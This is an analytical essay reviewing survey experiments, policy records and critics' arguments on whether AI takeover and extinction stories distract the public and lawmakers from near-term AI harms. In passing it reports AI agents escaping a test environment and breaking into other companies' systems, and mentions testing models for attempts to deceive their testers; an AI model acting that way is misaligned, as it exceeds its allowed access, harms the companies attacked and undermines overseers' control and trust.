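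In Study 1, participants rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question, which they call *capability*, mixed several things together, since someone could believe that AI is capable of wiping out humanity but almost certainly won't. So in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (the chance of an outcome within the next ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it happened). Study 3 used all three ratings.

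The takeover headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, so these effects are 7% and about 6% of the scale's four-point range. A rise of 0.25 would result if a quarter of the readers moved up one point and the rest did not change.

Even this may slightly overstate the effect. Study 3 also asked the capability question on a scale from 1 to 10, and ratings rose by 0.31 points, or 3.4% of the scale, with weaker statistical support. The ratings measure what people think AI could do, not how frightened they are. The article's main text gives no figure for whether the headlines made a catastrophe within ten years seem more likely.

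### What happened to concern about near-term harms

If takeover stories distract people from near-term harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how the takeover headlines affected each rating. The adjusted P values account for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of near-term harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Share of scale | P | Adjusted P |
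|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | +4.5% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | +3.0% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | +1.6% | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | +4.0% | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | +0.8% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | −4.7% | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | +1.2% | 0.45 | 0.67 |

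Most of these effects are small increases. Takeover headlines may make AI seem more dangerous in general, and therefore also more capable of spreading misinformation or making biased decisions.

The awkward result is the impact rating in Study 2. People who had read about takeover thought near-term harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points, which is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Study 3 repeated the question and found a slight rise instead, but "no significant effect" can mean either that there was no effect or that the study was too imprecise to detect one. The published figures are enough to check which. A P value of 0.45 means that the result was about 0.755 standard errors from zero, which gives the standard error (SE) and an approximate 95% interval:

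$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{0.11}{0.755} \approx 0.146, \qquad 0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.146 \approx -0.18 \text{ to } +0.40$$

By the usual standard, Study 3 rules out a fall of more than about 0.18 points, or 2% of the scale. It could have missed a fall of 0.1 points, but 0.42 is well outside the interval.

The results of Studies 2 and 3 are 0.53 points apart, though, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, so Study 3 doesn't simply cancel Study 2. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, which might matter. Each person in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of harm, while each person in Study 3 rated all the statements. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, less than 2% of the scale. So there is good evidence that five takeover headlines don't cause a large drop in concern about near-term harms, but they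 could still cause a small one.

The article's title says flatly that takeover narratives "do not distract". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talk of distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

### The correction for many tests

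Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. If none of the 69 hypotheses were true, about 3.5 would still pass by luck on average ($69 \times 0.05$). Adjusting P values raises them to account for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each P value by the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi's adjustment raised P values less. With Study 3's 24 hypotheses, the Bonferroni correction would have raised the P value for existential capability on the 1–10 scale from 0.04 to 0.96, but their adjustment raised it to 0.25.

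The correction reduces false alarms but also makes real effects easier to miss. That makes it a cautious choice for claiming that headlines change people's minds, but not for claiming that they don't distract, because evidence of distraction becomes easier to dismiss. The fall in Study 2 had an unadjusted P value below 0.005 and an adjusted value of 0.051, just above the threshold. The difference between 0.051 and 0.049 is too small to separate no evidence from proof. A better reason to doubt the fall is that a larger study tested for it and didn't find it.

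### What five headlines can't show

Each participant saw the headlines once and answered questions immediately. Nobody contacted them a week later, so the effect could have lasted for hours or months. A single exposure also can't show what happens to people who see such stories every day, as many Americans did in September 2026. Repetition might increase their fear or make them used to the stories.

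By February 2024, people in the control group had also had many chances to read about AI takeover, through coverage of the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, which could be much smaller than the effect of the coverage as a whole. The fieldwork also took place two years before AI agents broke into other companies' systems, which may have made takeover headlines seem more believable.

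Because the control group read nothing, part of any effect may come from thinking about AI for a few minutes rather than from thinking about takeover. Comparing the takeover group with the group that read about benefits would better separate these effects.

Other limits could push the results either way. Prolific pays people to read what they are shown, while many newspaper readers would skip the story, so the experiments may exaggerate the effect of an ordinary headline. But a headline that ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times* is probably less alarming than the *Sun*'s android pictures. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by gender and political ideology, but people paid to take surveys may still think about technology differently from the public.

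The most serious limit for the distraction hypothesis is that participants can rate every danger a 9 even though they can't give every danger their full attention. Studies 1 and 2 also included rankings and a question about the importance of other issues in society, but the article's argument relies on the ratings. Participants also rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of near-term ones. This is strange if they took the existential scenarios literally, and suggests that the impact rating is a rough measure of what people think.

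### Longer articles

Five headlines are not much to read, and a full article might affect readers more. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Participants were in a control group or read one of three articles. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the dangers, another stressed promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

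The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. An article that more than quadruples the share of very alarmed people could matter politally even if the average changes little.

Support for action didn't consistently rise with perceived risk. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, although the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible than readers of the frightening article found theirs, and were more likely to think regulation would work. Support for a six-month pause was highest after the frightening article. The frightening and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would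 look for more information or talk to someone about the risks.

Johanna tested many things without firm hypotheses and advises caution for that reason. The experiment also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could explain the results. Johanna assigned the articles at random but could not do the same with emotions, so the evidence that fear caused the changes is weaker than the evidence that the articles did.

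In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about severe risks from AI. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, the readers had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI.

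Hou and colleagues measured this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't. For safety testing, the figure was only 37. To avoid repetition, they also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading. If the second set invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall even if the packet had no effect. The same problem affects the questions about losing control. Comparing the Doomsday readers with participants randomly assigned neutral articles would have solved this, but Hou and colleagues compared them only with their own earlier answers.

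### Before-and-after studies

Studies that ask people the same questions before and after a warning tend to find large changes in their answers. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of existential risks, has used this design more than once. *Paper Summary* describes a study in which Americans and Dutch people answered questions before and after seeing news articles or videos about human extinction from AI. In a later study of real news items, *AI X-risk in the News*, typical concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after people saw an item from *The Economist*.

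That is a quarter of the scale, more than three times the largest effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines on perceived existential risk. The *Economist* article may be more persuasive than a few headlines. But people who answer a question, read an article arguing for a higher answer and then see the question again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find, and some will answer accordingly. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how many did.

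The same doubt applies to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a study of a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI might kill everyone. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after.

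The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The biggest change was among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Their initial estimates weren't noticeably lower than everyone else's, so they weren't just catching up with the rest of the audience.

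These figures are weak evidence about the general public. Most people who go to an evening lecture called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already care about the subject, and 93% of this audience already thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their estimates. One of the two researchers was the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring.

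The difference between newcomers and experienced listeners is more believable, because everyone in the room was under the same pressure to give a higher answer. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result from a survey in which AI experts read about AI safety. Their average concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. People who already know the arguments probably have less reason to change their minds when they hear them again. If so, takeover stories should affect the public most when the idea is new to many people.

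### Menacing pictures and human-like wording

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the effect of the robot pictures that often accompany AI news. In March 2020 they asked 1,936 Americans from a nationally representative panel whether they supported developing AI, funding it publicly or banning it. Before answering, participants read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", that it could improve lives, both statements, or neither. They also saw either no pictures or one of three sets, one of which showed a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a murderous AI from the *Avengers* films.

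The warning about the end of humanity lowered support for AI from 2.50 to 2.41 on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. Support was significantly lower with the warning than with the sentence about improving lives, which scored 2.59. The pictures had no clear effect on their own, but the combination of picture and text mattered. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the sentence about improving lives.

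The gap between those two groups is 12% of the scale. It probably overstates the effect, because these were the most extreme of 16 groups of about 120 people each, and extreme results are usually partly due to chance. Still, it suggests that a picture of a Terminator has a larger effect beside a warning about extinction than beside an article on office software.

Critics also object to wording that makes AI sound human, such as "AI tries to save itself". In the main part of their experiment, Hou and colleagues tested this kind of language by making two versions of each of several neutral articles about language models and recommendation systems. One version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". With the results for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no difference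 on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control, and was inconclusive on the other. An article's content seems to matter more than whether its wording makes AI sound human. However, Hou and colleagues changed the wording only in calm explanatory articles, and a word such as "wanted" may have more effect in stories about machines escaping.

### Films and lasting effects

*The Terminator* may have shaped public fear of AI more than any newspaper, but experiments with films are scarce. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 young adults to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his robot helper, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a control film with no robot in a leading role. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what a humanoid robot is. Participants with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots,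 and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one.

Appel and colleagues questioned their participants again two weeks later and found that the results had held up. Theirs is the only one of these experiments to show an effect lasting beyond the day of the experiment. It shows that a story can shape people's ideas about a machine for at least two weeks, but the sample was tiny, and because the robot in the film is friendly, the study doesn't show that a frightening film has a lasting effect on fear.

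Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports preliminary findings that people who had seen more films about robots felt more positive towards robots. Films may make robots familiar, or people who like robots may choose to see films about them. Researchers writing for Good Authority, a political science site, examined whether activists' talk of "killer robots" had caused American opposition to autonomous weapons. They concluded that most people objected to the weapons themselves, and that casual exposure to *Terminator* references probably had little influence on attitudes, although deep immersion in science fiction might affect them.

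### Whether extinction messages make people act

Some campaigners think warnings about extinction don't move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, though they still want the public to demand rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe.

The study's main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person saw 15 random sets of four short messages, drawn from 18 written for the study, three on each of six themes. From each set, people picked the message most likely and the one least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition, a method called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

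MaxDiff is good at ranking messages, but it doesn't measure how well any of them works. One theme would rank first and another last whether all 18 messages would get people to contact their representatives or none would lead to any action. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not measure attitude change, so their result is compatible with Johanna's finding that a frightening article makes people slightly more likely to say they will engage with the subject. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One badly received message about an AI therapist was enough to lower the average for the whole mental health theme.

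The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that co-wrote the paper, states the finding more strongly in its summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*, than the body of the paper does. The summary describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the body of the paper, existential risk came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

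Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They took these ideas from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI. The point about death is hard to reconcile with one of their own examples, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. They credit the film with raising public concern, although it is full of reminders of death. They reply that viewers could relate to the subject because many remembered the Second World War. That answers the objection about personal experience, but doesn't explain why the reminders of death didn't put those viewers off.

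Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after famous warnings, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped when news broke about teenagers who had died after long conversations with chatbots. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who hear about a particular death have details to look up, whereas a one-sentence statement about extinction gives them much less to search for. They also wrote ten months before Coxon's resignation, which drew responses from politicians in both American parties within days.

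Campaigners may be able to use both approaches. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how focus groups reacted to messages about AI risk in July and August 2026. Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally future catastrophes. Engagious reports that this order appealed to liberal and conservative men and women. But because these were focus groups rather than an experiment, they can't show that the same messages would have done worse in a different order.

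A proper test would randomly assign people a message about extinction, jobs or something unrelated, then count how many in each group signed a real petition. Hoes and Gilardi included petition-signing among their 19 outcomes, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

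## Whether takeover stories draw attention from near-term harms

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, takeover headlines did little or nothing to reduce readers' concern about near-term harms. Many critics would still hold the distraction hypothesis, because they worry more about lawmakers, funders and AI companies being distracted than about readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, still calls the question contested. It treats the experiments as evidence against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" but leaves open how takeover stories affect regulation, funding and expertise.

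The hypothesis is really several claims that need different evidence.

| What takeover stories might reduce | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Readers' concern | People who read them care less about near-term harms |
| News space | Outlets run fewer stories about near-term harms when takeover stories increase |
| Lawmakers' time | Near-term bills and rules stall when takeover is in the news |
| Money and researchers | Funders or scientists switch from near-term harms to takeover |
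| Blame | People hold companies less responsible for what their products do now |

The claim that takeover stories take news space from near-term harms looks weak, at least over long periods. Existential risk appeared in only about 3% of AI articles up to October 2024, too few to have displaced much other coverage. The effect could be larger in a week like the one after Coxon's resignation.

### The critics' case

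In June 2023, a month after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also thought this image let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, so that people with other kinds of knowledge went unheard.

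That August, Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a broader case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. The harms they listed included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing research that misdirects "regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and urged policymakers to rely on scholars who study how AI affects people now.

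The word "imaginary" is important to this argument. Hanna and Bender wrote that language models understand nothing and cannot reason, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. That claim has held up poorly, since OpenAI's agents have now solved the Navier–Stokes problem and broken into other companies' computers. Neither event shows that a takeover is coming, but both make it much harder to dismiss the idea by saying that the machines can't do anything. Hanna and Bender's list of present harms doesn't depend on that claim and has held up much better.

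An essay in the online magazine Undark suggests why companies might prefer to talk about extinction. Its author expected "action" on the risk to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories, which would cost "a pittance" compared with reversing AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment. That was a reasonable guess about the one-sentence statement of 2023, which committed nobody to anything. It fits the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence poorly, because a prohibition would cost the companies far more than a workshop.

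The charge came back after Coxon's resignation. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) declined to guess what Altman, Amodei and Musk really believed, but argued that their warnings conveniently spare them from dealing with the damage that AI is already known to do. Lennard also found the timing suspicious, because people across the political spectrum had begun to oppose data centres and AI in classrooms.

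The timing has a simpler explanation. An employee had just resigned in front of an enormous audience, his colleagues had agreed with him, and reporters were asking the executives for a response. If the executives hoped people would forget about data centres, it doesn't seem to have worked. A photograph accompanying *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* (Higdon, 2026) shows protesters at a Memphis City Council meeting on 20 October, during nationwide walkouts to "freeze AI".

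Ball made the same charge on the same day as Lennard, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), and added that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues instead that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged armies and health services to use it before it is ready. If takeover stories contribute to that, they cause near-term harm directly, without distracting anyone. The little evidence available suggests the opposite effect on ordinary readers, since Hou and colleagues' "Doomsday" packet left people with a worse opinion of AI. But that study did not deliberately include the hospital managers or generals who would be buying AI.

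Many academics already believed the distraction hypothesis before ChatGPT. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars disagreed about how likely superintelligence was but agreed that the topic drew attention away from AI's opportunities and from more diverse voices. One said that the wonderful stories in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books make their subject easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk. The interviews are good evidence of what these experts thought, but they can't show that the stories actually drew attention away from other issues.

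### The argument taken apart

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the charge most carefully, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstructed it from newspaper articles, blog posts and the *Nature* editorial as an argument with two premises.

The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from the harms AI does today.

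Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each supposed effect of talk about existential risk happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from near-term harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is the obvious cause, and it probably also caused much of the worry. Executives dominate the debate about AI, but they have long dominated debates about other industries, and tobacco and energy executives did so by playing risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

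They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported", which seems fair, though a lack of evidence for distraction isn't evidence against it. Some of their counterexamples are also unconvincing. Google's chief executive called his company's inaccurate AI images "unacceptable" after a public scandal, which is weak evidence that companies like discussing present harms. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and would look bad if the charge were true.

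They concede that some distraction is possible, because the two kinds of risk sometimes need different work. For example, a laboratory worried about bias might clean its training data, while one worried about takeover might think this useless.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Price, a philosopher, had a different objection to the *Nature* editorial. Suppose that looking into a danger costs $c$, that the danger would do damage $L$ if it happened, and that looking into it would prevent it. The effort is then worthwhile if the probability $p$ satisfies

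$$p\,L > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

As $L$ grows, the probability needed to justify the effort shrinks. This is one way to express the slogan "big bang, low bar", though Price doesn't write out this relationship.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Managers had overruled engineers who warned that rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests using commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. Even that would be a lot for something that could kill everyone, because a 1-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average.

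Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe the way they can measure the failure rate of a seal. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either, and that people who must decide have to use rough expert judgments. The second is that the principle would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable for tiny probabilities but says the probabilities AI experts give, such as Hubinger's "more than 10%", are nowhere near tiny.

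Price concludes from this that people need only a modest case to investigate the danger, but must be almost certain it isn't real to tell everyone to stop talking about it. He thinks the editors of *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to be that certain, and calls their dismissal "little short of reckless".

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to ignore takeover altogether, but a much weaker one to the distraction hypothesis. A person can agree that takeover deserves some attention and still think that it gets too much, or that it draws attention away from people AI is already harming.

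The formula also assumes that the effort works. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that money and policy attention go to rules that nobody can design until the threatening system exists. If so, the effort would be wasted even if $L$ were enormous. This objection was stronger before 2026. An AI that escapes its test environment gives engineers something definite to work on, even if it is far from superintelligent. The same paper lists job displacement as a documented harm, citing more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which sounds more like a forecast.

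### What moved in 2023

In 2023, hardly anyone on either side checked whether attention to existential risk had displaced work on near-term harms. The main exception is an online analysis from late that year, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on. It examines what happened to several indicators after the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement had put existential risk in the news.

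The main policy evidence that takeover stories had not drawn attention from near-term harms was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of extinction would take resources from addressing existing harms, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later is better evidence for the critics, since three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

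The author also used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of them, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League rose with interest in existential risk, by 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. Interest in copyright fell by 0.3, roughly the drop from a middling day to one that ranks 62nd out of 100. Interest in "AI ethics" fell by only 0.1, but this complicates the finding because the phrase describes the whole field that critics say is losing attention.

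These estimates are reliable only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. When an extinction warning makes the news, reporters call Bender for the opposing view, and readers then look Bender up. This could also explain why several critics gained followers on Twitter faster than before. People who follow a critic for rebutting extinction warnings aren't necessarily learning about wrongful arrests, and a critic who spends the week writing rebuttals has less time for other work.

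The author, who worked in AI governance, admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction and called each indicator weak on its own. The data also end in 2023. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending both its protections against bias and its safety-testing rules. Anyone who cites the order as proof that both concerns can prosper together should also mention its revocation.

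### Money and researchers

The same analysis included grants from two large American foundations. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost quadrupling its yearly support from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its support for Hanna's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

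The organisations that critics expected to suffer were doing rather well a few months after the warnings. But foundations plan grants long in advance, and the Ford Foundation had already chosen to fund this kind of work. Uncommitted money, such as a government research budget or a new donor's fortune, is the most likely to be redirected. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026, when AI attracted much more money and worry.

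Undark's point about cost also counts against this version of the hypothesis. If companies can satisfy the demand for action on extinction by spending very little, that spending can't be taking much money from anything else.

Researchers may be scarcer than money. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats co-authorship as the most direct sign of collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics. Its network includes 4,564 authors, after excluding those with only one paper. The network can show how separate the fields are, but not whether one takes researchers from the other. To find that out, someone would have to follow individual careers and ask whether young researchers who chose to study takeover would otherwise have studied bias or worked outside both fields, for example on advertising software.

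### Whether the two worries help each other

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Both have led Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were defending their own field. Their more useful argument is that present harms can make later ones worse. If apps designed to be addictive are damaging people's mental health, society will be less able to deal with every other threat. They also argued that only people who watch the newest systems closely can see some near-term dangers, such as the use of language models to help make weapons.

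Brauner and Chan likewise argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article for Time, that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Some measures serve both purposes. For example, an independent auditor with access to a company's models can test them for racial bias and for attempts to deceive their testers. A law that makes companies pay for the damage they cause gives them a reason to be careful about both.

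People with different concerns about AI may disagree about other measures. Someone worried about takeover may want the government to license a few large developers and ban the public release of powerful models. Someone worried about corporate power may think this would favor the largest companies, and want open models that outsiders can inspect. Policymakers can't fully satisfy both people, because they want opposite rules.

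The two camps have helped each other in practice, though they don't seem to like each other much. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision that would have blocked many state AI laws for years. The provision's opponents included groups that campaign for children and artists as well as groups worried about catastrophe. Narayanan, a critic of the 2023 extinction statement, wrote in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He said fears about its effect on policy had not come true either, and that the two coalitions had often benefited from each other's work.

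### Lawmakers' time

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of which AI risks American officials have written about. It covers 684 federal documents about AI, enacted and proposed, from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the risks each document mentioned and judged whether the document described measures in any detail.

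| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud and scams | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
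| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

Only 38 documents mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, the category closest to takeover. Washington has neglected jobs and the environment, as critics say, but it has neglected takeover about as much, so takeover can hardly have taken much time away from them. A critic could fairly add the documents on dangerous capabilities and on weapons, since extinction warnings may have encouraged those too. That would bring the total to at most 273, because one document can be counted in several categories. Many of the added documents probably concern people misusing AI.

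The count adds up six years of documents, so it can't show whether near-term proposals became rarer after the warnings of 2023. A five-page bill that dies in committee counts as much as a law. The count leaves out general laws on subjects such as fraud and discrimination, which already cover some of what AI does. It also stops eight months before the extinction debate became, in the words of Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), "a gut-level question for lawmakers".

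Events since then allow a rough test. The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced that month. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Takeover stories didn't prevent the ban, and it's hard to see how they could have helped it. It followed a scandal early in the year, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, made sexualised pictures of real people, including children, so lawmakers could point to victims and had a product to ban.

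The same amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. These duties are some of the Act's most important protections against near-term harms. They had been due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review in July 2026. The distraction hypothesis predicts this kind of delay, so we need to know what caused it.

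The timing makes takeover stories an unlikely cause of the delay. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and the amendment took effect in July 2026, before Coxon resigned. Between those dates, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) observed that people had "moved on" from extinction and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. If talk of takeover had been holding back near-term rules, they should have advanced more easily when there was less of it. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, and it also wanted to reduce costs for European business.

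A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the damage happened earlier. In late 2023, negotiators spent much of the final AI Act talks arguing about the most powerful general-purpose models, and the duties for those models began on time in August 2025. The EU therefore put rules that cover large-scale dangers into effect before those for hiring and credit. This is the best evidence from 2025 and 2026 for the policy version of the hypothesis. But the rules for general-purpose models also cover copyright and transparency, and different people were writing the high-risk standards. Blaming takeover talk for the delay would require showing that the people writing those standards would have finished sooner without it.

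The desire to help European business seems a more likely cause. Higdon accuses the industry of using both utopian promises and doomsday threats to escape regulation, and the promises fit this case much better. A government has a reason to postpone costly rules if it expects AI to bring economic growth, but not if it expects AI to kill everybody.

In the United States midterm elections, held eight weeks after Coxon's resignation, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's review of the elections in November 2026. This suggests that takeover stories had not crowded out near-term harms.

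The candidates would probably have said mostly the same things without Coxon. Campaigns settle their main themes months in advance, and Lennard's own examples of opposition to data centres and classroom AI date from before Coxon resigned or from the same week. The warnings may have helped the near-term issues by making AI in general a better subject for a speech, but they may also have taken a few minutes from those issues in every debate. Eight weeks of campaigning is too short to tell. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide a better test, because it makes laws and has limited time for hearings and floor debate. If it passed a law on catastrophic risk that also overrode the states' laws on deepfakes or hiring, it would be trading protection against near-term harms for protection against catastrophic ones.

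### Who gets the blame

Takeover stories could help companies by changing whom people hold responsible, even if people stay just as concerned about present harms. Bender, who has made this charge for years, told CNN in a report carried by the Oregon television station KTVZ that companies may be able to go on stealing data and exploiting workers for longer if regulators can be made to focus on science fiction. Bender made a similar complaint to the BBC in May 2026, which the Tech Policy Lab quotes in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, from the UW Newsroom, describes a paper by ethicists who also criticize the reporters who invite such predictions.

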